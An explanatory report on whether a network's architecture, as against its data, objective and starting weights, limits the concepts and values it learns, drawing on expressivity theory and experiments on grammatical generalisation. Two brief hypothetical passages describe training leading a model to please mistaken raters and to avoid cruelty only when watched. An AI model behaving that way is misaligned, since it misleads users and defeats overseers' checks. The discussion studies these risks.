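# Does a network's architecture limit the concepts and values it can learn?

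## What the question asks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Before training begins, people choose the network's architecture, the fixed design of its parts and the connections between them. People disagree about how far that choice determines what the network can learn to represent and which outcomes it can learn to favour or avoid.

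Suppose two networks with different architectures train on the same text, which includes accounts of torture, reports on slaughterhouses, memoirs of boarding school and the judgments of war-crimes courts. Must both networks learn a concept of cruelty, and must both become averse to it?

Two real language models come close to this case. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, both released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, differ mainly in design. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the original's attention layers with recurrent layers (both kinds are explained below). They kept most of the training recipe, but the hybrid got a slightly improved mix of text. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) gave both models the same passages and compared the probability each assigned to the word that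 came next. The hybrid's probability was about 4 per cent higher on average for nouns, verbs and other content words, and about 2.4 per cent higher for function words such as "of". The gap almost disappeared on long stretches of repeated text. So the design had a small effect that varied with the kind of text. We cannot tell from these scores whether either model has a concept of cruelty, let alone an aversion to it.

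### Networks and training

A network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Units that work side by side form a *layer*, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The network's *representation* of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces.

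Training sets the weights. A language model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program computes a loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program then works out how L would change with each weight w and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

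w ← w − α ∂L/∂w

Here α sets the size of the step. Olmo 3 and its hybrid counterpart each have about seven billion weights, and their main training run covered about six trillion tokens. Nobody defines cruelty for the model during such a run. If something like the concept appears, it does so because it lowered the loss or accompanied something else that did.

Four designs recur in the research. The simplest is the *multilayer perceptron*, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Nothing in the design marks two inputs as neighbours, so a multilayer perceptron would learn about as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way.

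A *convolutional network* applies one small set of weights at every position in an image. As *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) explains, this design builds in the assumption that if a local pattern matters in one place, it matters everywhere. An edge detector that works in the top left corner also works in the bottom right, without further training.

A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one item at a time and uses each item to update a memory of fixed size. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the classic version, and Mamba is a newer one. This kind of memory is good for tracking things that change. But it is compressed and loses detail, as Ai2 explains in its account of the Olmo pair, so the network can't retrieve an exact earlier word.

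The *transformer*, the standard design for language models, can use information from any earlier point in the text. Its central operation, attention, computes for each position how strongly to draw on each earlier position. The drawback is that the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

### Four things that shape the result

Architecture is one of four things that produce a trained network. The others are the training data (the examples it learns from), the training objective (the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as prediction error or reward) and the starting weights (random or left by earlier training). To find out what one of them contributes, an experimenter changes it and holds the rest fixed.

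*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of architecture's effect. Networks had to sort handwritten characters into twenty classes after seeing five examples of each, a task where random guessing is right 5 per cent of the time. Starting from random weights, convolutional networks classified 73.6 per cent correctly, multilayer perceptrons 28.5 per cent and transformers 11.9 per cent.

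The same experimenters also varied the data. They first trained networks on other alphabets to find good starting weights for the task. Transformers trained this way on all thirty available alphabets then scored 89.6 per cent on new ones, while those trained on only twelve ancient alphabets scored 55.4 per cent. Having fewer alphabets cannot by itself explain the drop, because transformers trained on five European alphabets did as well as those trained on all thirty.

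Two copies of a network could play the same text adventures with different objectives. One would earn reward for points, the other for points minus a penalty whenever its character hurts someone. Their play would probably diverge, and they would then encounter different scenes, so in practice it can be hard to change the objective without also changing the data.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a small convolutional network to classify photographs and varied the scale of its random starting weights. Every version classified more than 99.5 per cent of the training pictures correctly. On new pictures, accuracy differed by 26.5 percentage points between scales, and far longer training did not close the gap. Many different settings of the weights fit the same training pictures, and anything other than the data that makes a learner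 favour one of them is called *inductive bias*. The result applies only to training with small steps, however, and the usual techniques for improving accuracy on new data removed the dependence on the starting weights. The training procedure therefore also affects what a network learns, and a fair comparison of architectures has to hold it fixed as well.

A network's starting weights can come from earlier training instead of being random. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes language models that were trained on piano music or protein sequences before being trained on any language.

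### An older debate

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over how much of the mind is innate and how much comes from experience. Elman, Bates and colleagues (1996), developmental scientists who worked with neural networks, argued in *Rethinking Innateness* that the word "innate" combined several claims, and they divided it into three. Innate *representations* would be detailed, synapse-by-synapse wiring of the cortex that amounts to knowledge before any experience. Innate *architecture* covers the types of neuron, the layering and circuitry within a region, and the pathways between regions. Innate *timing* is the schedule of development, including when connections grow and die back and which sense matures first.

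In *Innateness and Emergentism*, Bates, Elman and colleagues (1998) argued that innate representations of this kind are rare at best in higher cognition, though they rejected the blank slate just as firmly. They gave two reasons. First, when experimenters reroute signals from the eye into the auditory cortex of a young animal, that cortex forms maps of the visual field. Second, the brain has some 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, but the genome, by the estimate they used, has only about 10<sup>6</sup> genes to specify them. Neither point is conclusive. A small set of instructions can generate a large structure, and some philosophers have doubted whether facts about cortical wiring bear on innate mental representations at all. But the division into three levels does not depend on whether the argument succeeds. Elman (1999) later defined an outcome as innate if one or more of the three levels significantly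 constrain it, *given the inputs to be expected* from the environment, so an innate outcome can still depend on experience.

Bates and colleagues also described the division in terms of artificial networks. Innate representations correspond to the starting weights, and innate architecture corresponds to units, layers and connections. Timing corresponds to the order in which data arrive and to changes in the learning rate, so it falls partly under data and partly under the training procedure. The division has no separate category for the training objective. This omission matters little for grammar, their main test case, but it matters for values, because an animal's counterpart to a training objective would be something like its built-in pleasures and pains.

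Starting with knowledge already in the weights, which they found implausible in the cortex, is routine in AI. Developers who want to shape a language model's behavior usually start with the weights left by pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, rather than with random weights. These pretrained weights already hold a great deal of knowledge. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) concludes that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from a network with the same architecture that is trained from scratch.

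### Concepts and values

In this report, a *concept* is a distinction that a network represents, can apply to new cases and uses in its further processing. A *value* is a lasting tendency to choose outcomes because they have some feature. A network can represent a feature without having this tendency.

When a network processes the sentence "The boys held the cat under the water and laughed", its activity may contain information about cruelty that can be read out. To test this, a researcher records the network's activity on many sentences, some cruel and some not, and trains a *probe*, a very simple classifier, to tell them apart from the activity alone. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the information is there. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, did this for six moral categories, one of them care versus harm, and remarks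 that detecting moral content is "a low bar". A high score may be even weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers check for this with control tasks that give words random labels.

In the next state, the network uses the information. The same paper describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who erased from a model's activity the direction that a probe had found and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the model still predicts that the cat's owner will be "horrified" after the erasure, it probably wasn't using what the probe found. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such a case in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts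 of the activity that stood for the objects, but altering those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, altering them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little there. Probes can therefore miss a concept that the network uses, as well as detect one that it doesn't use.

In the last state, the network acts to avoid cruelty. Suppose it works as an assistant and can choose between two pranks for a school party that would get equally many laughs, one of which would humiliate a particular child. A network with the value picks the other prank. It also avoids cruelty in unfamiliar settings and when nobody has mentioned cruelty, and its choice changes when the cruel option changes, even if the wording and the user's apparent wishes stay the same. Without that last condition, a network that had only learned to avoid certain words would count as having the value. Passing the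 probe and erasure tests doesn't show that a network has the value, because a network that *sought out* cruelty would also need the concept and would pass them just as well.

### Three strengths of "constrain"

The claim that architecture constrains what a network learns can mean at least three things, and evidence for the weakest version does not support the strongest.

On the strongest reading, the question asks whether an architecture can make a concept impossible to learn, so that no setting of the weights would produce it. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) distinguishes the architecture, which fixes a class of possible functions, from the training procedure, which selects one of them. Some impossibilities of this kind are provable. Recalling a text of length n exactly can require carrying forward on the order of n bits, and Merrill and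 colleagues show that a recurrent network whose memory holds only on the order of log n bits cannot do this, whatever its weights. Experimental results are roughly consistent with this. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) found that purely recurrent models still had difficulty looking up a number in a long phone book, however much text they trained on.

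A weaker claim is that the architecture makes a concept unlikely. Suitable weights exist, but ordinary training seldom finds them. The transformers of Bencomo and colleagues are a case in point. Anyone who saw only the 11.9 per cent from a random start might have put the task beyond the design, and yet the same design reached 89.6 per cent after the preliminary stage. (That stage tuned the step sizes too, so the starting weights cannot take all the credit.)

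The architecture may instead only make the concept slower to learn. Waleffe and colleagues trained a transformer and a recurrent model, Mamba-2, on the same data and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After 1.1 trillion tokens, the recurrent model was 17 points behind. In a second pair of runs, with 3.5 trillion tokens and somewhat different training settings, it was 1.4 points behind. Slower learning can still keep a network from learning a concept when there are few examples. If one design needs a thousand examples to learn a distinction and another needs a million, only the first will learn it from a text that contains ten thousand.

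The answer may differ for concepts and values. There is some reason to expect different architectures to learn many of the same concepts, because the same distinctions help in predicting the same text. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) matched internal features of a transformer and a Mamba model and found an average correlation of 0.74, against 0.76 for two transformers that differed only in their random seed. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the closest matches were mostly simple features, such as single words or punctuation marks, and cruelty is a far more complex concept. The argument from shared text is weaker still for values. To predict text well, a model has to continue a torturer's letters as accurately as a nurse's diary, which gives it a use for the concept of cruelty but no evident reason to be averse to it. If the aversion comes from later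 training on conduct, architecture could still affect what the model learns, for instance by making it easier to learn to avoid cruel words than to avoid cruelty.

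## What an architecture rules out and what it only makes less likely

The classic example of an architecture that rules out a concept is the single-layer perceptron, which has no layer between its inputs and its output unit. Minsky and Papert made its limits famous in 1969. Suppose such a network must detect whether Anna broke her word. The first input, x₁, is 1 if she said she would come to a party and 0 if she said she would stay away. The second, x₂, is 1 if she came and 0 if she didn't. She broke her word when exactly one of the two is 1, a function that logicians call exclusive-or.

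The output unit answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, where training sets the two weights and the constant b. To get all four cases right, it has to satisfy four inequalities:

- b ≤ 0 (she said she would stay away, and did)
- w₁ + b > 0 (she said she would come, and didn't)
- w₂ + b > 0 (she said she would stay away, and came)
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 (she said she would come, and did)

The second and third inequalities add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and the first and last add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No numbers satisfy both, so training cannot teach this network to recognise a broken promise, let alone to avoid breaking one.

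A designer can easily remove this limit by adding two units between the inputs and the output. The first is active when at least one input is 1, the second is active when both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Alternatively, she can keep the original layers and add a third input equal to x₁x₂. Whether a network can represent a concept therefore depends on how the designer encodes the inputs as well as on the architecture.

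Attention has a similar gap. In the standard transformer, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set it out, each word enters the network as the sum of two vectors, one for the word and one for its position. Take away the position vector. Word i in an attention layer then computes

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is a vector computed from word j, and αᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that word i gives to word j. Both depend only on which words they are. If someone reorders the sentence, the terms of the sum change places and the total stays the same. The rest of the layer processes each word separately, so the order can't enter there either. Through every layer, then, each word has the same vector in "The guard struck the prisoner." as in "The prisoner struck the guard." A network that reads its answer from the full stop must give both sentences the same answer.

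If nothing in a network's activity distinguishes the attacker from the victim, the network could still be averse to sentences about striking, but it could not hold a value that depends on who harmed whom.

Position vectors solve the problem, and Bencomo and colleagues' transformers had them. A causal mask also works. It lets each word draw only on itself and earlier words, so "struck" draws on "guard" in one sentence and "prisoner" in the other. The full stop draws on the same words in both sentences, so one masked layer is not enough, but in a second layer it can pick up the difference from "struck".

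### What universal approximation leaves out

Nobody builds language models from either of these limited designs. In 1989, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved a version of the *universal approximation theorem* for multilayer perceptrons. For any continuous function g on a closed, bounded region of inputs and any margin of error ε > 0, some multilayer perceptron with a single hidden layer computes a function F such that |F(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the region. If we could write "how cruel is this option?" as a continuous function of a fixed list of numbers, some network would approximate it as closely as we liked. The theorem may therefore seem to show that architecture hardly matters once the two limited designs are excluded.

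The theorem gives no useful upper limit on how large the network must be. A simple construction with an extra layer shows why. It divides the region into small cells and gives each cell a few units that produce the right output there. With 100 inputs and ten cells along each, there are 10<sup>100</sup> cells. Cleverer constructions need far fewer units for many functions, but the theorem doesn't show that one exists for cruelty. It also doesn't cover inputs outside the region or texts of unlimited length.

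The universal approximation theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A network could fit a thousand training examples of cruelty and still misjudge the next one without contradicting the theorem.

### Fixed depth and written-out steps

The most important known limits on transformers concern long chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose five children have identical lunch boxes, one containing peanuts, and they swap boxes n times. To protect an allergic child, a system has to work out where the peanuts ended up. A recurrent network can update its memory after each swap. A transformer processes all the swaps at once, and its number of layers fixes how many operations it can perform one after another, however many swaps there are.

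Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that *threshold circuits* can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. Each gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that these circuits can simulate any transformer whose numbers have on the order of log n bits. They suggest that making a model highly parallel probably reduces its expressive power. *Transformers in Uniform TC<sup>0</sup>* (2024) extends the result to transformers with far higher precision than any practical computer would use.

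The lunch-box problem probably lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>. Following swaps among five objects is as hard as any problem in NC<sup>1</sup>, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of n. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the problem for every n, whatever its weights. But a large enough transformer can solve it up to any given maximum length, such as a hundred swaps.

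Writing out intermediate steps, known as *chain of thought*, lifts the limit. If the transformer writes down where the peanuts are after each swap, it only has to combine the last note with the next swap. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those without. In later work, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) showed that a transformer can follow any system with finitely many states using a number of steps proportional to n. Transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time if the number of steps grows as a power of n.

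Here too, a network that can express a solution will not necessarily learn it. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a theorem by Kraus and colleagues about transformers that write out their steps, use a finite alphabet and have standard position encodings. Within their model of learning, anything such a transformer can learn from short examples and extend correctly to longer ones still lies in TC<sup>0</sup>. A programmer could set the weights by hand to track the lunch boxes through a list of any length, but if the task lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>, training on short lists would not reliably produce those weights.

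*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares theory and experiment. It sorts tasks into levels by how a program may change its variables, and matches each level with designs that can express every task in it. The table includes Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent layer. Each update in its restricted form can keep or shrink the memory's contents, and the full form can also reverse their sign.

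| Change to a variable | Example | A design that can express all such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | Transformer with fixed-precision numbers |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Restricted Gated DeltaNet |
| Change by its own value | x = x + 5 | Idealised transformer that averages over its best matches, with log n bits |
| Swap | (x, y) = (y, x) | Full Gated DeltaNet |

When the researchers trained models directly on these tasks, models with recurrent layers could solve the first three kinds on sequences much longer than those they trained on, but managed swaps only to a limited degree. Transformers did not learn swaps even at the lengths they trained on, which fits the theory. They also failed at set-once tasks on longer sequences, although in theory they can express these tasks. The open pretrained models in the study, including two versions of Olmo 3, did well on set-once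 tasks and failed completely on swaps. Commercial models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families did well on the first two levels but scored almost zero on the hardest problems.

The same paper shows that an impossibility proof can fail in practice. An earlier theorem held that the restricted kind of recurrent network could not tell whether a string of identical letters had an even length, but it assumed exact arithmetic. Real computers round numbers, and the researchers constructed a network of the restricted kind that uses the rounding to do the task.

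### Has anyone settled the assumption?

Some limits on transformers don't depend on any unproved assumption. A computer with very little memory (on the order of log n bits) can simulate the uniform TC<sup>0</sup> circuits in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, and theorists have known since the 1960s that some problems need far more memory. So without written-out steps, no fixed-depth transformer of this kind can determine the winner from every position in certain board games when the board can be any size. The limit in the lunch-box example does depend on the assumption that TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup>, and Merrill and Sabharwal's conclusion that transformers cannot compute everything computable in polynomial time depends on a similar one. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that any proof that a problem lies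 outside uniform TC<sup>0</sup> would immediately give a limit on transformers.

The many complexity theory results of autumn 2026 are a reason to recheck the assumption that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, highlights one showing that random coin tosses add no power to computers with very small memories (L = BPL). Both of these classes contain all of NC<sup>1</sup>, so their equality doesn't settle the assumption. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, observes that none of the October results brings anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the best-known question about the limits of efficient computation.

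In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The proof shows that computing a polynomial called the permanent takes more than a polynomial number of these operations. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it offers no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup> was still an assumption in the state-tracking paper of 3 November, and there is no sign that anyone has proved or refuted it since.

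Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a modest strengthening of the known kind of lower bound on the wires in threshold circuits, for a problem like the lunch boxes, would separate the two classes. As of August 2026, nobody had published the stronger bound. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow explains that the larger question of P versus NP, which was still open on 3 December, is difficult because a proof that P ≠ NP would have to show, among much else, that every possible set of weights in a neural network fails. For a single unit, four inequalities were enough to show this.

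### A preference among solutions

Most concepts that matter for values are probably not beyond a modern architecture in this strict sense. The architecture may still make some of them unlikely. Bayes' rule gives a way to describe this. Let f be a function that the network could compute and D the training data. Then

P(f | D) ∝ P(f) P(D | f)

P(D | f) measures how well f fits the data. If f gives definite answers and the data contain no errors, P(D | f) is 1 when f gets every example right and 0 otherwise. P(f) is the *prior*, the probability of f before any data arrive. For a neural network, we can define P(f) as the chance that the network computes f when its weights are drawn at random, as they are before training. The prior therefore depends on the distribution of the starting weights as well as on the architecture.

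The unit that could not recognise a broken promise has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, which allow sixteen possible functions. Suppose w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The unit then computes "always yes" about 28 per cent of the time and "always no" equally often. It computes "at least one input is 1" about 4 per cent of the time and "both are 1" about 1.5 per cent of the time. It never computes exclusive-or. A strict limit like this is a prior probability of exactly zero, which no data can raise.

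Larger networks also favour simple functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a general bound of roughly this form:

P(f) ≤ 2<sup>−aK(f) − b</sup>

K(f) is an estimate of the length in bits of the shortest description of f, for example the compressed size of its table of outputs. The constants a and b do not depend on f, and this b is different from the unit's b. If a is 1, a function that takes ten more bits to describe has an upper bound about a thousand times lower.

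They tested this on a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. It has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion sets of random weights would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. Some functions did recur many times, and they were simple. But the bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be rare, and the bound can't be used to predict which of two equally simple functions a given architecture is more likely to produce.

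The preference for simplicity can also change while the architecture stays the same. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) increased the scale of the random weights in deep networks until the preference faded. The networks could still fit their training data, but they did worse on new inputs when the function to be learned was simple.

### How data overturn a prior

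Suppose a system learns from choices between pairs of pranks and could learn either of two rules, "reject the prank whose description contains cruel words" or "reject the prank that hurts somebody". Say the prior odds are 1000 to 1 against the second rule, perhaps because a list of words is simpler to implement. For each example, we update the odds by multiplying them by the ratio of the probabilities that the two rules assign to it.

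In most ordinary examples, the hurtful prank also has the cruel description, and both rules predict with equal confidence that it will be rejected. The ratio is therefore 1, and even a million such examples leave the odds at 1000 to 1.

Suppose two pranks are described in equally cheerful words, but one consists of telling everybody in the class except Priya where the picnic is. The second rule predicts with certainty that the human chooser will reject that prank. Neither description contains cruel words, so the first rule gives each prank an equal chance of being rejected. If the chooser rejects the hurtful one, the example favours the second rule 2 to 1. Starting from odds of 1000 to 1 against the second rule, nine such examples reduce them to almost 2 to 1 (1000 to 512). The tenth brings them to 1000 to 1024, slightly in favour of the second rule. After twenty, the odds in its favour are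 more than 1000 to 1.

A different architecture might start with odds of a million to 1 against the second rule, and would then need twenty examples instead of ten. Even a large difference between architectures can therefore be overcome with only a few more examples, provided the examples distinguish the rules. Otherwise the difference remains, however many examples are added. Architecture matters most when the data fit more than one rule, which helps to explain why differences between image networks shrink as their training sets grow.

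The rules learned in real experiments behave in much the same way. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on sentences that fitted two grammatical rules, and found parts of it that implemented each rule. When they added sentences that fitted only one rule, the parts that implemented the other disappeared.

### Do the data leave values open?

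There is good reason to think that training data often don't settle what a system should care about in new situations. This is important if architecture matters most where the data are ambiguous.

Suppose an assistant has learned from thousands of conversations not to hurt people. The rules "don't hurt the person you are talking to" and "don't hurt anybody" lead to the same behavior in nearly all of these conversations, since the user is usually the only person the assistant can affect. Later, a town puts the assistant in charge of its water supply during a drought. The mayor, the only person talking to it, asks it to keep the golf course green with water the prison needs. The two rules now require different actions, and if the training examples never distinguished them, something other than the data has to determine which one the assistant follows.

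Extra data can also make a network more likely to learn a rule that the developers don't want. Suppose that training rewards the answers that human raters like. "Help the user" and "please the rater" usually lead to the same answer, but they differ when the rater is mistaken, for example about a safe dose of a medicine. Training then rewards the answer that the rater mistakenly prefers. Such examples distinguish the two rules, but they make the network more likely to learn "please the rater".

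Pretraining text contains many cases that separate such rules, including novels that describe polite cruelty and endless arguments about harm to strangers. But a model can predict a novel well by learning the *concepts* without adopting the values, so as evidence about the model's own values the novel has a ratio close to 1. The examples that count are in the later training that shapes conduct, where developers can deliberately write cases that separate the rules. Ten good examples may be enough, but thinking of the rival rule is harder than writing them. An example that separates "reject cruel words" from "reject cruelty" may do nothing to rule out "reject cruelty when somebody is watching".

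The ambiguity of data about values leaves much room for inductive bias, but for a language model much of that bias probably comes from earlier data rather than from architecture. The later training starts from pretrained weights, so the relevant prior is no longer the chance that *random* weights compute a rule. If a model has already learned to represent cruelty, learning "reject cruelty" may need only a small change to its weights, while a network that starts from scratch would have to learn the concept first. Bencomo and colleagues found that good starting weights nearly removed the differences between architectures in a small concept-learning task.

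### Real training is not Bayesian sampling

Real training starts from one set of weights and follows the slope of the loss, but the argument so far treats it as drawing random weights repeatedly until a set fits the data. Real training might regularly reach functions that random weights almost never compute, in which case P(f) would be a poor guide to what networks learn.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis (2021) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. They trained networks many times from different random weights and recorded how each one labelled a small set of new inputs. They also estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same labels. The two frequencies agreed closely over many orders of magnitude and for several architectures, and the details of the training procedure had a smaller effect. This is good evidence for small classifiers,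 but the estimates relied on approximations, and nobody has made the same comparison for a large language model, let alone one trained with rewards.

Other results show that the "almost" in the title matters. In experiments by Das and colleagues, the usual techniques for improving accuracy removed the influence of the starting weights' scale, which a true Bayesian sampler would have kept. Ahuja and colleagues describe earlier work in which transformers moved towards a different grammatical rule long after they had fitted their training data perfectly. The data had not changed, so by the simple calculation the odds should not have changed either. The calculation therefore cannot predict which rule a particular network will have learned at a given point in training.

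The argument about ambiguous data requires a much weaker assumption than exact Bayesian sampling, though. If two rules give the same loss on every training example, the loss does not favor either, so the architecture, starting weights and training procedure determine which one the network learns. Longer training may change which rule it learns, as it did in the grammar experiments, but the examples still cannot show which rule the developers intended.

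## Experiments that separate architecture, objective, data and starting weights

When two rules fit the training data equally well, experimenters can find out which one a network learned by testing it on inputs where the rules disagree. The longest series of such experiments uses the grammar of English questions.

To turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front: "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. The first goes by word order and moves whichever auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") comes first. The second goes by phrase structure and moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it stands. The rules disagree about "My walrus who doesn't sing does move":

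- Word order: "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"
- Phrase structure: "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

Experimenters train a network only on questions where the rules agree and test it on sentences like the last one. The usual score is how often the network's question begins with the word that the phrase-structure rule predicts. A network that follows word order scores zero, although it makes no mistakes on the kinds of question it trained on. The training set also contains statements for the network to copy unchanged, and some of these have a clause after the subject, so the network has seen the construction before.

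Chomsky argued that people must have an innate preference for rules based on phrase structure, because children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules and yet all learn the right one. Other linguists dispute how rare these sentences are. With a network, we can test what has to change before it prefers phrase structure.

### Building the tree into the network

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, varied the architecture by training 100 copies of each of nine recurrent designs, which combined three kinds of recurrent unit with two kinds of attention or none. With one kind of attention, networks built from LSTM units had a median score of 5 per cent, while networks built from a similar unit, the GRU, scored 78 per cent. One cause seems to be that an LSTM, unlike a GRU, can hold numbers outside the range −1 to 1 in its memory, which makes it easier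 for the LSTM to count words and so track their positions. When the experimenters limited the LSTM's memory to that range, its score rose to 43 per cent.

The GRU's success did not carry over to a second task, putting sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. A network that follows phrase structure makes the verb agree with "zebra" and produces "swims", while one that follows word order makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", and produces "swim". Every recurrent design that could do the task at all made the verb agree with the nearest noun at least 95 per cent of the time. So something about the GRU favoured the right answer on the question task, but it was not a general tendency to follow phrase structure. A test of values could mislead us in the same way, because a system that rejects the hurtful prank in one test may be responding to something peculiar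 to that test.

Only one design generalised by phrase structure on both tasks, scoring 99 and 94 per cent. Its computation followed the sentence's parse tree. It combined "my" with "walrus", combined the result with the next phrase, and so on up to the whole sentence. The same design scored only 5 and 7 per cent when the correct trees were replaced with ones that simply branched to the right. An ordinary GRU scored 35 and 0 per cent even when brackets in the text marked the correct structure. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require an architecture with syntactic structure, at least for a system that learns from text alone.

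However, the successful network had more information than most of the other networks, because the experimenters gave it the parse of every sentence, including the one it was supposed to produce. It could also learn the word-order rule. When they trained it on questions that unambiguously followed that rule, it chose the first word correctly every time, so its architecture made the rule unlikely but didn't rule it out.

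### Earlier training and longer training

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) produced the preference without any trees by changing the starting weights. They took four transformers pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text and trained them further on the ambiguous questions. In English these models scored between 59 and 99 per cent, while a small transformer with random starting weights scored 7 per cent. The size and design of the pretrained models can't explain the difference, because the same models with randomised weights also relied mainly on word order. Presumably the pretraining text contained many questions that distinguish between the rules, in which case the preference still came from data, but at an earlier stage of training.

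Architecture still affected how readily pretraining produced the preference. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) compared pretrained transformers of different shapes and found that extra weights helped much more when they made the network deeper than when they made it wider. The fitted line relating accuracy to size had a slope of 0.70 for added layers, against 0.13 and 0.25 for two kinds of added width. Simple text also helped, as networks trained on speech addressed to children acquired the preference from about a tenth as much data as those trained on web text or Wikipedia.

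This last result may not be general. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, trained models on equal amounts of child-directed speech and Wikipedia in English, French and German. The models trained on Wikipedia did better on subject–verb agreement in all three languages (71 against 60 per cent for English next-word predictors). Those trained on child-directed speech did better on one English test, partly because of its items about questions. Questions make up 40 per cent of the utterances in the English child-directed data. The benefit that Mueller and Linzen found may have a similar explanation, although they also found it for passive sentences.

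Earlier experimenters had stopped training when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, changed only the length of training. They trained ordinary transformers from random weights for 300,000 steps. The average score on sentences where the rules give different answers was below 40 per cent at the usual stopping point, but later reached 80 per cent or more. Depth mattered here as well. Most networks of intermediate depth succeeded, while very shallow and very deep ones seldom did. So the earlier failures showed what transformers learn by a certain point in training, and some of those networks had also been too shallow or too deep.

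### What the network has to predict

Murty and colleagues had also used a different training objective from most of their predecessors. Ahuja and colleagues noticed this and compared five objectives on five datasets.

The walrus sentence shows the difference between the two main ones. The statement, its full stop and the marker that asks for a question make eleven tokens, and the question makes another ten. Next-word prediction counts the loss on all of them:

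L = −Σᵢ₌₁²¹ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

The *sequence-to-sequence* objective, which McCoy and colleagues used, starts the sum at i = 12, so the network is trained to predict the question but not the statement.

Only networks trained on next-word prediction scored high on all five datasets. They averaged about 75 per cent on English questions, with some runs at 100. The experimenters also varied the depth, width and number of attention heads of networks trained with the other objectives, but none scored above 60 per cent. The experimenters suggest that phrase structure is the simpler account of whole sentences, even though "move the first auxiliary" is the simpler rule for questions alone. In Bayesian terms, the objective changes what the prior for simplicity applies to.

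They then retested recurrent networks. A GRU trained on the question alone learned the word-order rule, as before. A GRU trained to predict every word learned the phrase-structure rule. The objective was therefore at least partly responsible for what had looked like a limitation of recurrent networks. But the retest covered only questions and not the tense task, which had shown that the GRU's earlier success was a fluke.

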